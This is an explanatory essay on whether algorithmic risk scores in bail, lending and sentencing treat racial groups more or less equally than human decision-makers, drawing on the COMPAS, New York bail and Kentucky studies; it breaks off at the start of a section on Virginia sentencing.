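# When automating a decision reduces human bias, and when it makes it worse

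## What would count as an algorithm being less biased than a person?

Courts, banks and employers use algorithms to help decide who goes home before trial, who gets a loan and who gets an interview. Most of these algorithms turn recorded facts about a person, such as age or past convictions, into a risk score, a number that estimates how likely that person is to have a bad outcome, such as missing a court date or defaulting on a loan. Designers train each algorithm to predict a recorded outcome, called its target. Sometimes a judge or loan officer reads the score and then decides, and sometimes the institution decides by the score alone.

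In 2016 the US news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a commercial risk score, using data from Broward County, Florida. It found that Black defendants who did not go on to reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to have been labelled high-risk, as *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) recounts. This is a serious finding, but it doesn't show whether Broward's judges were any fairer without COMPAS. A court that drops a biased score goes back to relying on judges, who are not neutral either. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in courts, lists experiments and studies of court records in which judges favoured their own group.

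The practical question is whether an algorithm is more biased than the people it replaces. Answering it requires a human baseline, which is the decisions people made, or would have made, in the same cases without the algorithm. The algorithm could be more biased than that baseline or less. Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues show that, under one set of theoretical assumptions, algorithms strictly reduce discrimination compared with a world in which humans make all the decisions. They offer this result as a benchmark, so anyone who expects the opposite has to say which assumption fails.

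### Raw gaps and conditional gaps

The simplest measure of unequal treatment is the raw gap, which is the difference in how often two groups get a given decision, with nothing held constant. It doesn't separate differences in how a bank treats the two groups from differences between the applicants themselves.

The conditional gap is the difference in treatment between members of two groups who would have the same outcome, such as two borrowers who would both repay. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) compare white and Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct before trial. They attribute about two-thirds of New York City's raw gap in release rates to this kind of unequal treatment.

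An invented example shows how the two measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply for bank loans, and 800 of those in group A and 600 of those in group B would repay. A loan officer is fairly good at spotting reliable borrowers but is consistently harder on group B. The bank then replaces the officer with a perfect predictor, which approves everyone who would repay and nobody else.

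| | Loan officer | Perfect predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals among A's 800 good borrowers | 720 (90%) | 800 (100%) |
| Approvals among A's 200 bad risks | 100 (50%) | 0 |
| Approvals among B's 600 good borrowers | 480 (80%) | 600 (100%) |
| Approvals among B's 400 bad risks | 160 (40%) | 0 |
| Overall approval rate, A and B | 82% and 64% | 80% and 60% |
| Raw gap | 18 points | 20 points |
| Conditional gap | 10 points | 0 |

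The raw gap widens because more of the people previously approved in group B would have defaulted. In group B, 120 good borrowers gain a loan and 160 people who would have defaulted lose one, a net fall of 40. In group A the net fall is 20. A reliable borrower's chance of a loan in group B has risen from 80% to 100%, but a reporter who had only the approval rates would conclude that automation had hurt the group.

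The raw gap is still useful, because the conditional gap takes the difference in repayment as given, and that difference may have an unjust history. Arnold and colleagues make the same point about bail. Differences in misconduct risk may reflect heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods, or discrimination in housing and jobs, and their measure holds those differences fixed to isolate what the judge adds. Someone who cares about the total effect on group B has good reason to watch both gaps.

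The conditional gap is also an average, and averages can hide things. In Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, the formula amounts to this:

conditional gap = (gap among people with good outcomes × their share of the population) + (gap among people with bad outcomes × their share)

For the loan officer, both gaps are 10 points, so the weights of 70% and 30% make no difference. But another lender might favour A's good borrowers by 9 points and B's bad risks by 21. The two weighted terms then cancel, and the conditional gap is zero even though B's good borrowers are still at a 9-point disadvantage.

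### Prejudice, statistical discrimination and disparate impact

A conditional gap can have several causes. One is prejudice, which means treating a group worse out of dislike or because of a false stereotype. Another is statistical discrimination, which means judging a person by their group's average because information about the individual is poor. For example, a loan officer who knows little about an applicant from group B, but correctly believes that the group defaults more often, may refuse a reliable applicant without any ill will. Automation can remove a decision-maker's prejudice, but it does not by itself provide better information about individual applicants.

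A rule can also produce a gap between groups when nobody considers group membership. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled against an employer that required a high school diploma for promotion. The rule applied equally to everyone, but it shut out most Black employees, and the diploma had little to do with doing the job well. The case gave rise to the legal doctrine of disparate impact, under which a neutral rule can discriminate through its effects if it lacks sufficient justification. The other main US doctrine, disparate treatment, concerns intent. Many risk scores leave out race by design, so a charge of disparate treatment rarely fits them, but a charge of disparate impact may.

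The appropriate statistical comparison depends on the legal doctrine. Analysts looking for disparate treatment usually compare groups after controlling for everything on file. In *Griggs*, that would have meant comparing Black and white workers with the same diplomas, which would have hidden the effect of the disputed diploma requirement. Economists call this problem included-variable bias.

Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, show how much the choice of controls can matter, using 2.2 million stops of pedestrians by New York police between 2008 and 2011. Officers frisked 44% of the white pedestrians they stopped, 57% of the Black pedestrians and 58% of the Hispanic pedestrians, a raw gap of 13 to 14 points. The gap shrank to 3 or 4 points when the researchers controlled for everything recorded before the frisk, but was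 about 15 points when they controlled only for the estimated chance that a person was carrying a weapon. The longer list of controls included "furtive movements", which officers recorded more often for some groups and which predicted weapons poorly. The estimate of risk is uncertain because police rarely learn what an unfrisked person was carrying, but the gap stayed above 7.5 points even when the researchers allowed for a large error in that estimate.

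That last comparison resembles the conditional gap, but Jung and colleagues compare people with the same estimated risk, whereas the conditional gap is measured among people who would have had the same actual outcome. The two measures coincide for a perfect predictor but differ for any real score, and much of the dispute over COMPAS comes from that difference.

### Why an imperfect score cannot pass every test

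Suppose the bank replaces its loan officer with a cruder score that has only two values, high and low. In both groups, 90% of applicants with a high score repay, as do 40% of those with a low score. The score is calibrated, meaning that a given score carries the same chance of repayment in both groups. To match the total number of people who repay in each group, 800 members of group A and 400 of group B must have the high score. The bank lends only to applicants with a high score, and to all of them.

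It now approves 720 of A's 800 good borrowers (90%) but only 360 of B's 600 (60%). Among the bad risks, it approves 40% in group A and 10% in group B. The conditional gap is 30 points, three times the loan officer's, even though a score means the same thing in both groups and the bank applies a single rule.

Yet the officer does worse on a different test. Of the borrowers the officer approved, 12% default in group A and 25% in group B, while 10% of those approved by the score default in each group. The officer was therefore both lenient toward group B, judged by default rates, and hard on it, judged by the treatment of good borrowers.

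Better design cannot avoid this in general. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) consider three conditions: the score is calibrated within each group, people who will have the outcome get the same average score in both groups, and so do people who will not have it. The last two generalise the demand for equal error rates. They prove that a score can meet all three conditions only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates, the base rate being the share of a group that has the outcome. A score can come close to meeting all three only if one of those special cases nearly holds.

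The reason takes a few lines of algebra. Write μ for a group's base rate. Calibration forces the group's average score to equal μ. If people with the outcome average a score of x and people without it average y, then

μ = μx + (1 − μ)y

Equal average scores mean that x and y are the same in both groups. If the groups have different values of μ, this equation can hold for both only if x = 1 and y = 0, which means that prediction is perfect.

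Chouldechova reaches a matching result for yes-or-no labels such as "high risk":

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate of reoffending, and PPV is the share of people labelled high risk who reoffend. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders who get the high-risk label, and FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders who don't. In the Broward data, the base rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If PPV and FNR are equal across the groups, the false positive rate for Black defendants has to be about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. COMPAS's defenders had pointed out that a high-risk label meant about the same thing for both races, while ProPublica had pointed out that the errors fell unequally. With base rates that far apart, a label that meant the same thing for both races was bound to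 produce some inequality in the errors.

The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues applies to any way of assigning risk, including human judgement, so returning decisions to people does not remove the conflict between fairness measures. Someone still has to choose which mistakes matter more, and mathematics does not settle that choice. A calibrated score gives a judge no reason to read the same number differently for different groups. Equal error rates protect people who would have done nothing wrong from being misjudged more often because of their group. Different mistakes also harm different people. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, notes that in lending, the lender bears most of the loss from a bad loan, while the applicant bears the harm of a wrongful refusal. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical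 one", and choosing a measure is a value judgement in that sense.

The perfect predictor beats the loan officer on both the conditional gap and default rates, so we can rank them without choosing between those two tests. With the two-level score, the ranking depends on the test. A claim that an algorithm is fairer than people is strongest when it holds on several measures. Otherwise, anyone making the claim needs to say which measure they used.

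### Selective labels

The loan example depends on knowing which rejected applicants would have repaid, and no bank knows that. Outcomes exist only for people who were released, lent to or hired. *The Selective Labels Problem*, a 2017 paper by Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues, named this difficulty.

The loan officer's files for group B hold outcomes only for the 640 people the officer approved. Of these, 480 repaid, so the recorded repayment rate is 75%, while the true rate for the group is 60%. If a new algorithm would approve 100 of the 360 people the officer refused, the files can't show whether all 100 would repay, which would mean the officer was unfair to every one of them, or whether none would. D'Amour met this problem as a graduate student advising a small-loans company. It was easy to check the algorithm where it was stricter than the loan officers, because those loans had been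 made, but impossible to check it directly where it was more generous.

Assuming that refused applicants would have behaved like approved ones with the same recorded facts doesn't always fix the problem. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain that judges also react to things that are not in the data, such as signs of remorse or a gang tattoo, so the defendants they jail may differ from the ones they release even when the records match.

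Selective labels can distort an algorithm's training as well as its evaluation. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019), by Ashesh Rambachan and Jonathan Roth, describes a common class of prediction problems in which the more biased the original decision-maker was against a group, the more favourable the resulting algorithm is to it. If a prejudiced officer lends only to the safest members of a group, the group's recorded repayment looks excellent. Biased targets and inputs can have the opposite effect, making the algorithm less favourable to the group.

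### Replacement and advice

An algorithm can replace the person making a decision, or it can advise them by providing a score or recommendation that they may override. An algorithm that advises judges could have a smaller conditional gap than they do and still leave the gap in actual decisions unchanged, if judges ignore its advice. It could also widen the gap in actual decisions, if judges follow its advice for one group and override it for the other.

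*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) notes that people who override an algorithm may add valuable private information, or may bring back human biases and mistakes. Recommendations can also change people's behaviour for reasons unrelated to prediction. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) finds signs that a lenient recommendation protects judges from blame if a released defendant later commits a violent crime. A study that measures only the algorithm's accuracy will miss effects like these.

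### How researchers make the comparison

Many courts assign cases to judges at random, so the judges face similar defendants but release different shares of them. Suppose that, in one group of defendants, a judge who releases 70% sees 20% of those released misbehave, and that the rate is 22% for a judge who releases 80% and 24% for one who releases 90%. Extending the line suggests that 26% of the whole group would misbehave if a judge released everyone. Arnold and colleagues use this kind of extrapolation to estimate average risk by race, and from it the conditional gap in judges' decisions. In their study of algorithms, they extend the method to an algorithm's recommendations. The method deals with selective labels without a theory of how judges think, but it assumes that the line continues as expected beyond the most lenient real judge and that misconduct is the only thing the judge may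 lawfully weigh. It also measures only the gap in the algorithm's recommendations, not what would happen if a court adopted them.

The effect of adopting an algorithm is easier to study when some places adopt it before others. If the raw gap falls from 12 points to 8 in counties that adopt a score, and from 12 to 10 in counties that have not yet done so, the estimated effect is 2 points. Without the comparison counties, the whole 4-point fall would be attributed to the algorithm. The method assumes that the gap would have changed by the same amount in both groups if neither had adopted the score, and it cannot easily separate the score's effect from that of a new bail law or a round of training introduced at the same time. The estimate therefore includes the effects of everything that changed with adoption, including how judges reacted to the score. Simpler before-and-after studies are common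 and often weak. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of 22 observational studies of risk assessment that rated more than half as at serious risk of bias.

Cut-off rules give a cleaner comparison over a narrower range. If a lender automatically approves applicants who score 620 or more, those at 619 and 621 are nearly alike except in how the lender handles them, so the rule probably caused any sudden jump in approvals or defaults at the cut-off. The result holds for applicants near the cut-off but is weak evidence about an applicant at 500, and it fails if staff can move a favoured applicant over the cut-off.

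Randomised trials need the fewest assumptions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, of the Public Safety Assessment, a bail risk score based on age and criminal history. The judge received its recommendation in a random half of cases. Selective labels still make it impossible to count all the judge's errors, because nobody knows how many defendants given cash bail would have behaved if simply released. But random assignment makes that unknown share equal in both halves, apart from chance, so it cancels out when one half's error rate is subtracted from the other's. The trial can therefore measure how much the advice changed the judge's error rate, but not the error rate itself.

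The same trial gives only a range for how the error rate of the algorithm acting alone compares with the judge's. In 9.4% of the cases without advice, the judge demanded cash bail where the algorithm recommended release without a deposit. The algorithm might be right in all of those cases or wrong in all of them, so the range for the difference between the two error rates is nearly 19 points wide. Data from the other half of the trial and details of each case can narrow the range but not reduce it to a single figure. Other counties and other scores may also differ from the ones in this trial.

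Another kind of trial uses invented people. A researcher might send out matched applications that differ only in the name, then count the replies. This is a good way to detect whether a decision-maker reacts to race or sex as such. But as Arnold and colleagues point out, it misses any disparate impact that comes through the rest of the application, because the researcher has made that part identical.

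Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that in criminal justice, much of the research that compares algorithms with people directly consists of laboratory experiments, in which lay participants make predictions from the same few facts the algorithm gets. Simulated replacement instead starts from past decisions by real judges or loan officers. Researchers compute what the algorithm would have decided in each case and compare that with what the person decided. They can do this because, as D'Amour explains, an algorithm can be run on any past case, whereas nobody can rerun a loan officer. The results are easy to misread because the simulated decisions never took effect. Where the algorithm would have released a defendant whom the judge detained, or approved a loan that the officer refused, researchers can only estimate the outcome, and the estimate is subject to the selective labels problem.

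The comparison may also be unfair to the person. A judge passing sentence weighs retribution and deterrence along with the risk of another crime, and a simulation that scores only the risk can make the judge look careless for pursuing the other aims. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this the omitted payoff problem. It is less severe in bail, where the law in some places allows judges to consider little besides risk. A simulation also leaves out how people respond to a new system, such as applicants learning what the score rewards or managers moving the threshold after a bad year. Simulated replacement estimates what an algorithm could do if an institution handed over the decision and nothing else changed. In the courts that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, a judge still makes the final decision.

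## Would an algorithm have treated New York defendants more equally than judges did?

Two research teams used the same New York City court records, from 2008 to 2013, to study an algorithm that would decide whom to release before trial. One team reported that the algorithm could cut missed court dates by about a quarter while lowering the share of Black and Hispanic people in jail. The other found that a near copy of that algorithm discriminated against Black defendants, apparently more than the judges did. The results are compatible because the teams measured different things.

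A New York bail hearing usually lasts a few minutes. The judge sees the charge, the criminal record and a recommendation based on a six-item checklist from a local non-profit, then releases the defendant on a promise to return, sets cash bail or, rarely, refuses bail. The judge is not supposed to consider guilt or punishment at this stage. In most states judges weigh the risk that a defendant will miss court and the risk that the defendant will commit a new crime, but New York law required them to consider only the first.

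### Evidence of bias among judges

In 2018 David Arnold, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang published *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions*, a study of judges in Miami and Philadelphia based on an idea from the economist Gary Becker. A judge who holds everyone to one standard releases defendants up to the same level of risk, whatever their race. Among the defendants the judge is only just willing to release, white and Black defendants should then misbehave equally often. If the white defendants in this group misbehave more often, the judge has required Black defendants to look safer before releasing them.

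Case files don't show which defendants were at the margin, but the near-random assignment of judges helps identify them. Suppose strict judges release 70 of every 100 white defendants, of whom 14 misbehave, and lenient judges release 80, of whom 18 misbehave. The ten extra people released account for four extra cases of misconduct, a rate of 40%. If the same calculation for Black defendants gives 20%, judges are holding them to a tougher standard. In Miami and Philadelphia, marginal white defendants misbehaved substantially more often than marginal Black defendants, and the bias was stronger among inexperienced and part-time judges. The study also found signs that judges relied on stereotypes that exaggerated the danger of releasing Black defendants.

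This test compares defendants at the margin, so it cannot detect statistical discrimination, as Arnold and colleagues explain in their later study of New York judges. A judge who discriminates this way might hold both races to the same level of estimated risk and still jail harmless Black defendants more often than harmless white ones. The test also does not measure the size of the overall gap.

### How much of the judges' gap was unequal treatment?

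Arnold and colleagues therefore estimated the whole conditional gap in New York, whatever its cause. They used 595,186 cases heard by 268 judges. A defendant counted as misbehaving if they missed a court date or police arrested them again before the case ended.

Judges released 76.7% of white defendants and 69.5% of Black defendants, a raw gap of 7.2 percentage points. The gap was 6.8 points among defendants who came before the same court in the same period.

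They then estimated each race's average risk by extrapolating across judges to an imaginary judge who releases everyone. The city rotates judges through the courtrooms, so within a given court and period, defendants are assigned to judges almost at random. The extrapolation implies that if everyone were released, 34.6% of white defendants and 43.6% of Black defendants would misbehave.

The method needs only these two figures from outside the court records. The table shows a simplified version of the calculation, using raw averages.

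| Of every 100 defendants | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Judges released | 76.7 | 69.5 |
| Released and misbehaved | 20.4 | 23.1 |
| Released and behaved | 56.3 | 46.4 |
| Would misbehave if everyone went free (extrapolated) | 34.6 | 43.6 |
| Would behave if everyone went free (extrapolated) | 65.4 | 56.4 |
| **Release rate among those who would behave** | 86% | 82% |
| **Release rate among those who would misbehave** | 59% | 53% |

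Judges released 56.3 of the 65.4 white defendants who would have behaved, or 86%, and the other release rates are calculated the same way. The racial gap in release rates is about 4 points among people who would have behaved and 6 points among people who would not. Weighting these two gaps by each category's share of all defendants gives a conditional gap of 4.7 points. The published estimate, which also adjusts for court and period, is 4.2 points, or 62% of the total gap of 6.8 points. The remaining 2.6 points reflect the difference in risk between the racial groups.

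The extrapolation is the weakest step. Arnold and colleagues tried three ways of extending the line. One gives 4.2 points, and the other two both give 5.4. With white defendants' risk held at 34.6%, Black defendants' risk would have to be 51.6%, not 43.6%, for the gap to vanish. The researchers also tested the method on the misconduct predicted from each defendant's file, which they could calculate for everyone, jailed or not. The extended lines came close to the true averages.

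If police are quicker to arrest Black people who reoffend, rearrest records overstate Black defendants' risk, and the true conditional gap is larger than 4.2 points. Counting only missed court dates, which depend less on policing, gave a similar result. The choice of racial categories made much more difference. The main estimate counts Hispanic white defendants as white. Comparing non-Hispanic white defendants with all minority defendants raised the conditional gap to 11.2 points.

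Arnold and colleagues estimate that 87% of the judges had a gap that disadvantaged Black defendants. Newly appointed judges had smaller gaps, whereas in Miami and Philadelphia less experienced judges were more biased.

The team looked for causes by fitting a model in which each judge gets an imprecise signal of a defendant's risk and releases anyone who seems safe enough. In the model, judges held Black defendants to a tougher standard, since about 65% of white defendants at the margin of release would misbehave, compared with 58% of Black defendants. Judges also assessed Black defendants' risk less accurately. The researchers then simulated judges who applied one standard and had equally good information about both races. A conditional gap of 3.9 to 6.2 points remained, depending on which race's figures they adjusted, solely because average risk differed between the races. The two-level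 loan score had a conditional gap for the same reason.

### What happens if an algorithm ranks the defendants?

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, tested whether an algorithm would choose better than judges which defendants to release. They used gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree sorts people with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether they have missed court before. Boosting adds together many small trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. The algorithm used a defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, but not race or ethnicity. It was trained to predict missed court dates, which the paper calls "crime" for short.

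Judges and the algorithm disagreed most about high-risk defendants. Judges released 48.5% of the people the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1%. Of those released, 56.3% missed court, compared with about 15% of all released defendants.

Missed court dates can be observed only for defendants whom judges released, so the first test of the algorithm covered only decisions to jail more people. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants. The next fifth jailed 6.6 percentage points more, and their defendants missed court dates at a 9.9% lower rate. A court could have achieved the same reduction by starting with the most lenient judges' decisions and also jailing the released defendants whom the algorithm rated riskiest, which would have raised detention by only 2.8 percentage points. Everyone the algorithm would newly jail had in fact been released, so their outcomes were known.

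Judges erred partly because they were inconsistent. Kleinberg and colleagues trained another model to predict which defendants judges would jail, then simulated jailing defendants in order of that predicted likelihood. The simulated decisions had better outcomes than the judges' actual ones. Whatever moved judges away from their usual pattern, such as a defendant's manner in court, made their decisions worse on average.

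In the main simulation, the algorithm's risk ranking determines every decision. The court jails the highest-risk defendants first until it reaches a chosen detention rate. At the judges' release rate of 73.6%, missed court dates fall by 24.7%. The court could instead keep missed court dates at their existing level and cut detention from 26.4% of defendants to 15.4%.

This simulation does require guessing how some defendants would have behaved, because the algorithm frees people whom the judges jailed. Kleinberg and colleagues assumed that these people would behave like released defendants with similar records, then tried harsher assumptions. Even if the defendants whom lenient judges would also have jailed were three times as likely to miss court as predicted, the reduction at the same release rate would still be about 18%. The simulation also assumes that judges always follow the algorithm's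 ranking, but judges who are given real risk scores often don't follow them.

### What the ranking did to the racial make-up of the jail

Kleinberg and colleagues report what the racial make-up of the jailed population would be under several versions of the algorithm, each releasing the same share of defendants as the judges did. Black and Hispanic people made up 82.0% of all defendants.

| Release rule | Fall in missed court dates | Black share of jail | Hispanic share of jail | Combined |
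|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | – | 57.3% | 31.6% | 88.9% |
| Algorithm, no racial constraint | 24.7% | 59.8% | 30.2% | 90.1% |
| Algorithm, matched to the judges' racial shares | 24.6% | 57.3% | 31.6% | 88.9% |
| Algorithm, equal release rates for all groups | 23.0% | 48.8% | 33.2% | 82.0% |
| Algorithm, each group at the lower of its share under judges and its share of defendants | 22.7% | 48.8% | 31.6% | 80.4% |

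Detention rates measure unequal treatment better than shares of the jail population do, and they can be calculated from those shares. Judges jailed about 28.6% of Black and Hispanic defendants and 16.2% of everyone else. The unconstrained algorithm would jail 29.0% and 14.5%, widening the raw gap from about 12.4 points to 14.5, mostly because it would free more defendants who are neither Black nor Hispanic. Kleinberg and colleagues call the change very small given the sampling error. But the combined Black and Hispanic share of the jail population would rise from 88.9% to 90.1%, and the standard errors they report for the combined shares are about 0.2 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

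The claim that a court could cut missed court dates and also lower the minority share of the jail rests on the last two rows of the table. To match the judges' shares, the simulated court ranks defendants separately within each racial group and stops jailing Black and Hispanic defendants once it reaches a set number. The other constrained versions cap the groups' shares at lower levels. The constraint only slightly shrinks the reduction in missed court dates. With equal release rates across racial groups, the reduction is still 23.0%, because the algorithm ranks defendants by risk so much better than judges do that the court can give up some of the gain.

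But the court would have to look at each defendant's race and apply different risk thresholds to different groups, which invites a legal claim of disparate treatment. Equal release rates also leave a conditional gap when average risk differs between groups. When Arnold and colleagues simulated quotas that closed every judge's raw gap, they found a conditional gap of nearly 2 points against white defendants.

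### The same kind of algorithm, judged by its conditional gap

In their study of algorithms, Arnold and colleagues built a boosted-tree model like Kleinberg's. It used the same inputs, again excluding race, but predicted rearrest as well as missed court dates. They set it to release 73% of defendants, the same share that judges released.

To measure the algorithm's conditional gap, the researchers needed one more estimate than they did for a judge's, namely how often the algorithm recommends release for people who would misbehave. They could observe this only among defendants whom a judge freed, so they calculated it for each judge's released defendants, separately by race, and extrapolated to a hypothetical judge who releases everyone, as they had done for average risk.

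The algorithm's recommendations had a raw gap of 10.4 points, including a conditional gap of 7.9 points. A much simpler formula, based on the Public Safety Assessment, had a raw gap of 9.1 points, including a conditional gap of 6.7, so the complexity of the boosted trees does not explain the result. In the published version of the study, Arnold and colleagues conclude that both algorithms discriminate against Black defendants even though neither was trained on race data. Racial differences in criminal records and charges can still affect a score.

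The 2021 working paper is inconsistent about how the conditional gap changes with the release rate. According to its introduction, the gap grows as the algorithm becomes more lenient, but according to its results section, the gap grows as release rates fall. The results section must be right at the lenient end of the range, since there is no gap when the algorithm releases everyone. The 7.9-point figure applies only at the judges' release rate, so a court that chose a different rate might see a different gap.

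The algorithm's conditional gap was probably larger than the judges', but the size of the difference is uncertain. The algorithm's 7.9 points is nearly double the judges' 4.2, but the figures come from separate papers, and neither paper tests the difference between them. They are still more comparable than most figures from different studies, because they are based on the same sample, overall release rate and estimates of average risk. The algorithm's gap is also larger under all three ways of extending the line, at 7.9 to 8.6 points, compared with 4.2 to 5.4 for judges.

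The average also doesn't show whether the gap differs between people who would have behaved and people who would not. The published estimates allow a rough calculation of the algorithm's gap in each group, which can be compared with the figures for judges.

| White release rate minus Black release rate | Judges | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gap | 7.2 points | 10.4 points |
| Conditional gap | 4.2 points | 7.9 points |
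| Among those who would behave (rough) | 4 points | 2 to 3 points |
| Among those who would misbehave (rough) | 6 points | 16 points |

Most of the algorithm's conditional gap comes from risky defendants. It would release about 65% of the white defendants who would go on to misbehave, but only 49% of the Black defendants who would. Among people who would have behaved, the gap is small, and Arnold and colleagues could distinguish it from zero only at low release rates. The estimates are too imprecise to show whether the algorithm treats this group more or less equally than judges do. Someone who thinks equally risky people should get equal leniency therefore has a strong objection to the algorithm, but someone concerned mainly with inequality in jailing harmless people has much less reason to object than the 7.9-point figure suggests.

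### Why the studies seem to disagree

In both studies, an algorithm without racial constraints widened the raw gap. The minority share of the jail population fell in Kleinberg and colleagues' results because they added racial constraints to the ranking, which Arnold and colleagues did not. Neither team measured the conditional gap under a constrained algorithm. Designers can also build an algorithm to reduce the conditional gap directly.

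The teams also used different measures. Kleinberg and colleagues kept the release rate constant and counted missed court dates, so an algorithm does well in their simulation if it jails the defendants most likely to miss court. Arnold and colleagues measured the conditional gap and did not count how many cases of misconduct the court prevents. An algorithm that becomes better at spotting risky Black defendants than risky white ones can reduce missed court dates while widening the conditional gap.

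Holding the release rate fixed also leaves out what may be the largest benefit to minority defendants, a lower detention rate. If the court used the algorithm to cut the overall detention rate to 15.4%, with no rise in missed court dates, the rate for Black and Hispanic defendants would fall from about 29% to 19% even if everyone still in jail were Black or Hispanic. The raw gap between groups could therefore widen while many thousands fewer Black and Hispanic people went to jail. Whether this counts as more equal treatment depends on whether the groups are compared with each other or with how they fared under the judges. The benefit depends on the court choosing to use the better predictions to release more people.

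### Replacing judges only where they err

A court has options between keeping every judge's decision and automating them all. Arnold and colleagues simulated race-specific release quotas for only the 20% of judges with the largest estimated gaps, which cut the average conditional gap by 36%. Such quotas raise the same legal problem as separate risk thresholds, but the simulation shows that a minority of judges accounts for much of the gap.

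Another possibility is to automate only the decisions that judges get wrong in a predictable way. In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, published in 2024, Ashesh Rambachan used New York bail records to identify those decisions. A judge may free a risky defendant because the judge considers detention very harmful, or jail someone with a clean record because of something that is not in the file. Rambachan counts a pattern of decisions as a systematic mistake only if neither reason explains it. Roughly, the judge must be freeing one type of defendant who often misbehaves while jailing another type who would misbehave less often even under the worst plausible assumption. More lenient judges freed some defendants of that second type, and their records limit how bad the worst case can be.

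At least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes by this standard, and the mistakes clustered among defendants with very high or very low predicted risk. An algorithm did better than the judges in those decisions, but replacing judges in all decisions had no clear advantage, because the result depended on how heavily one weighs needless detention against misconduct. Rambachan's comparison covers those two harms but not racial gaps, so a court that automated only the decisions where judges made predictable mistakes would still have to check whether the conditional gap had narrowed.

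## What changed when courts gave judges risk scores?

The New York simulations assume courts follow the algorithm. Real courts almost always use a risk score as advice, so the score can change the racial gap only by changing judges' decisions.

### Kentucky's advice against money bail

Kentucky has scored defendants before trial since 1976. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes the version that took effect in March 2011, which had twelve yes-or-no questions and a maximum of 24 points. For example, a new charge while another case was pending added 7 points, and having no verified, settled local address added 2. A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 or more high. Judges saw the risk level but not the total. About 90% of cases were rated low or moderate, but judges released defendants without requiring them to pay bail in only 32% of those cases.

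In June 2011 a new state law recommended against money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. Judges could still demand it, and often did. If they had followed the recommendation every time, the release rate for these defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points, according to the American Constitution Society (2018), a US legal organisation. It rose by 4 points, from 63% to 67%.

Bail decisions changed more than releases did. Albright compared low- and moderate-risk defendants with high-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation. The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who avoided money bail rose by 10 to 15 percentage points relative to the high-risk group. Some of them would probably have paid bail and been released anyway, which may be why the release rate rose by much less.

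The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had not been doing, so Albright had to separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the score. Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the risk level changes but the recommendation doesn't. A jump in bail decisions there before June 2011 would show that judges were already using the levels, and by this test they were using them in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the remaining cases, Albright estimates that the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40% among defendants near the boundary between moderate and high risk.

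White defendants gained more from the law than Black defendants did. In the March 2024 version of the paper, Albright reports that the recommendation widened the gap in how often Black and white defendants with the same score received lenient bail, mainly because judges who saw more Black defendants changed their decisions less.

An invented example shows how this can happen without any judge treating the races differently. Suppose two judges each release 30% of moderate-risk defendants without money bail. After the law takes effect, the first judge releases 50% and the second 35%. If 80% of the state's white defendants but only 30% of its Black defendants come before the first judge, the statewide rates become 47% for white defendants and 39.5% for Black defendants. There is now a gap of 7.5 points where there was none, even though more Black defendants are released without money bail than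 before.

Megan Stevenson, the first researcher to study the Kentucky law, also concluded in 2018 that uneven responses across the state could widen racial gaps. Stevenson compared the trend before June 2011 with the trend afterward, so her estimates include the effects of anything else that changed at the same time. Albright's comparison with high-risk defendants removes the effects of changes that affected everyone, but not of changes that affected only the lower-risk groups.

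Individual judges may also have treated Black and white defendants differently. In an earlier paper, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Albright found that judges were more likely to override a moderate score and set cash bail if the defendant was Black. Stevenson told The Intercept (2020) that judges read a moderate score as low risk for white defendants and higher risk for Black defendants. That may be right, but the gap could also arise because judges see things that the score leaves out, or because the same score doesn't carry the same risk in both groups.

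The racial finding deserves less weight than the finding on leniency. Albright left the racial finding out of the abstract and introduction of the April 2025 version. Both still include the finding on leniency, although Albright lowered the estimate for defendants near the boundary from 50% to between 30% and 40%.

### Virginia's judges had other aims

At sentencing, unlike at bail, judges weigh punishment as well as risk. In the early 2000s Virginia added risk scores to its sentencing guidelines for nonviolent felonies and sex offenses. The state wanted to keep many low-risk nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison, and to allow longer sentences for high-risk sex offenders.

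*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) compares sentences before and after judges began receiving risk scores, both for defendants who were eligible for a score and for those who were not. It also compares defendants just above and just below the cut-offs where the recommendation changed.

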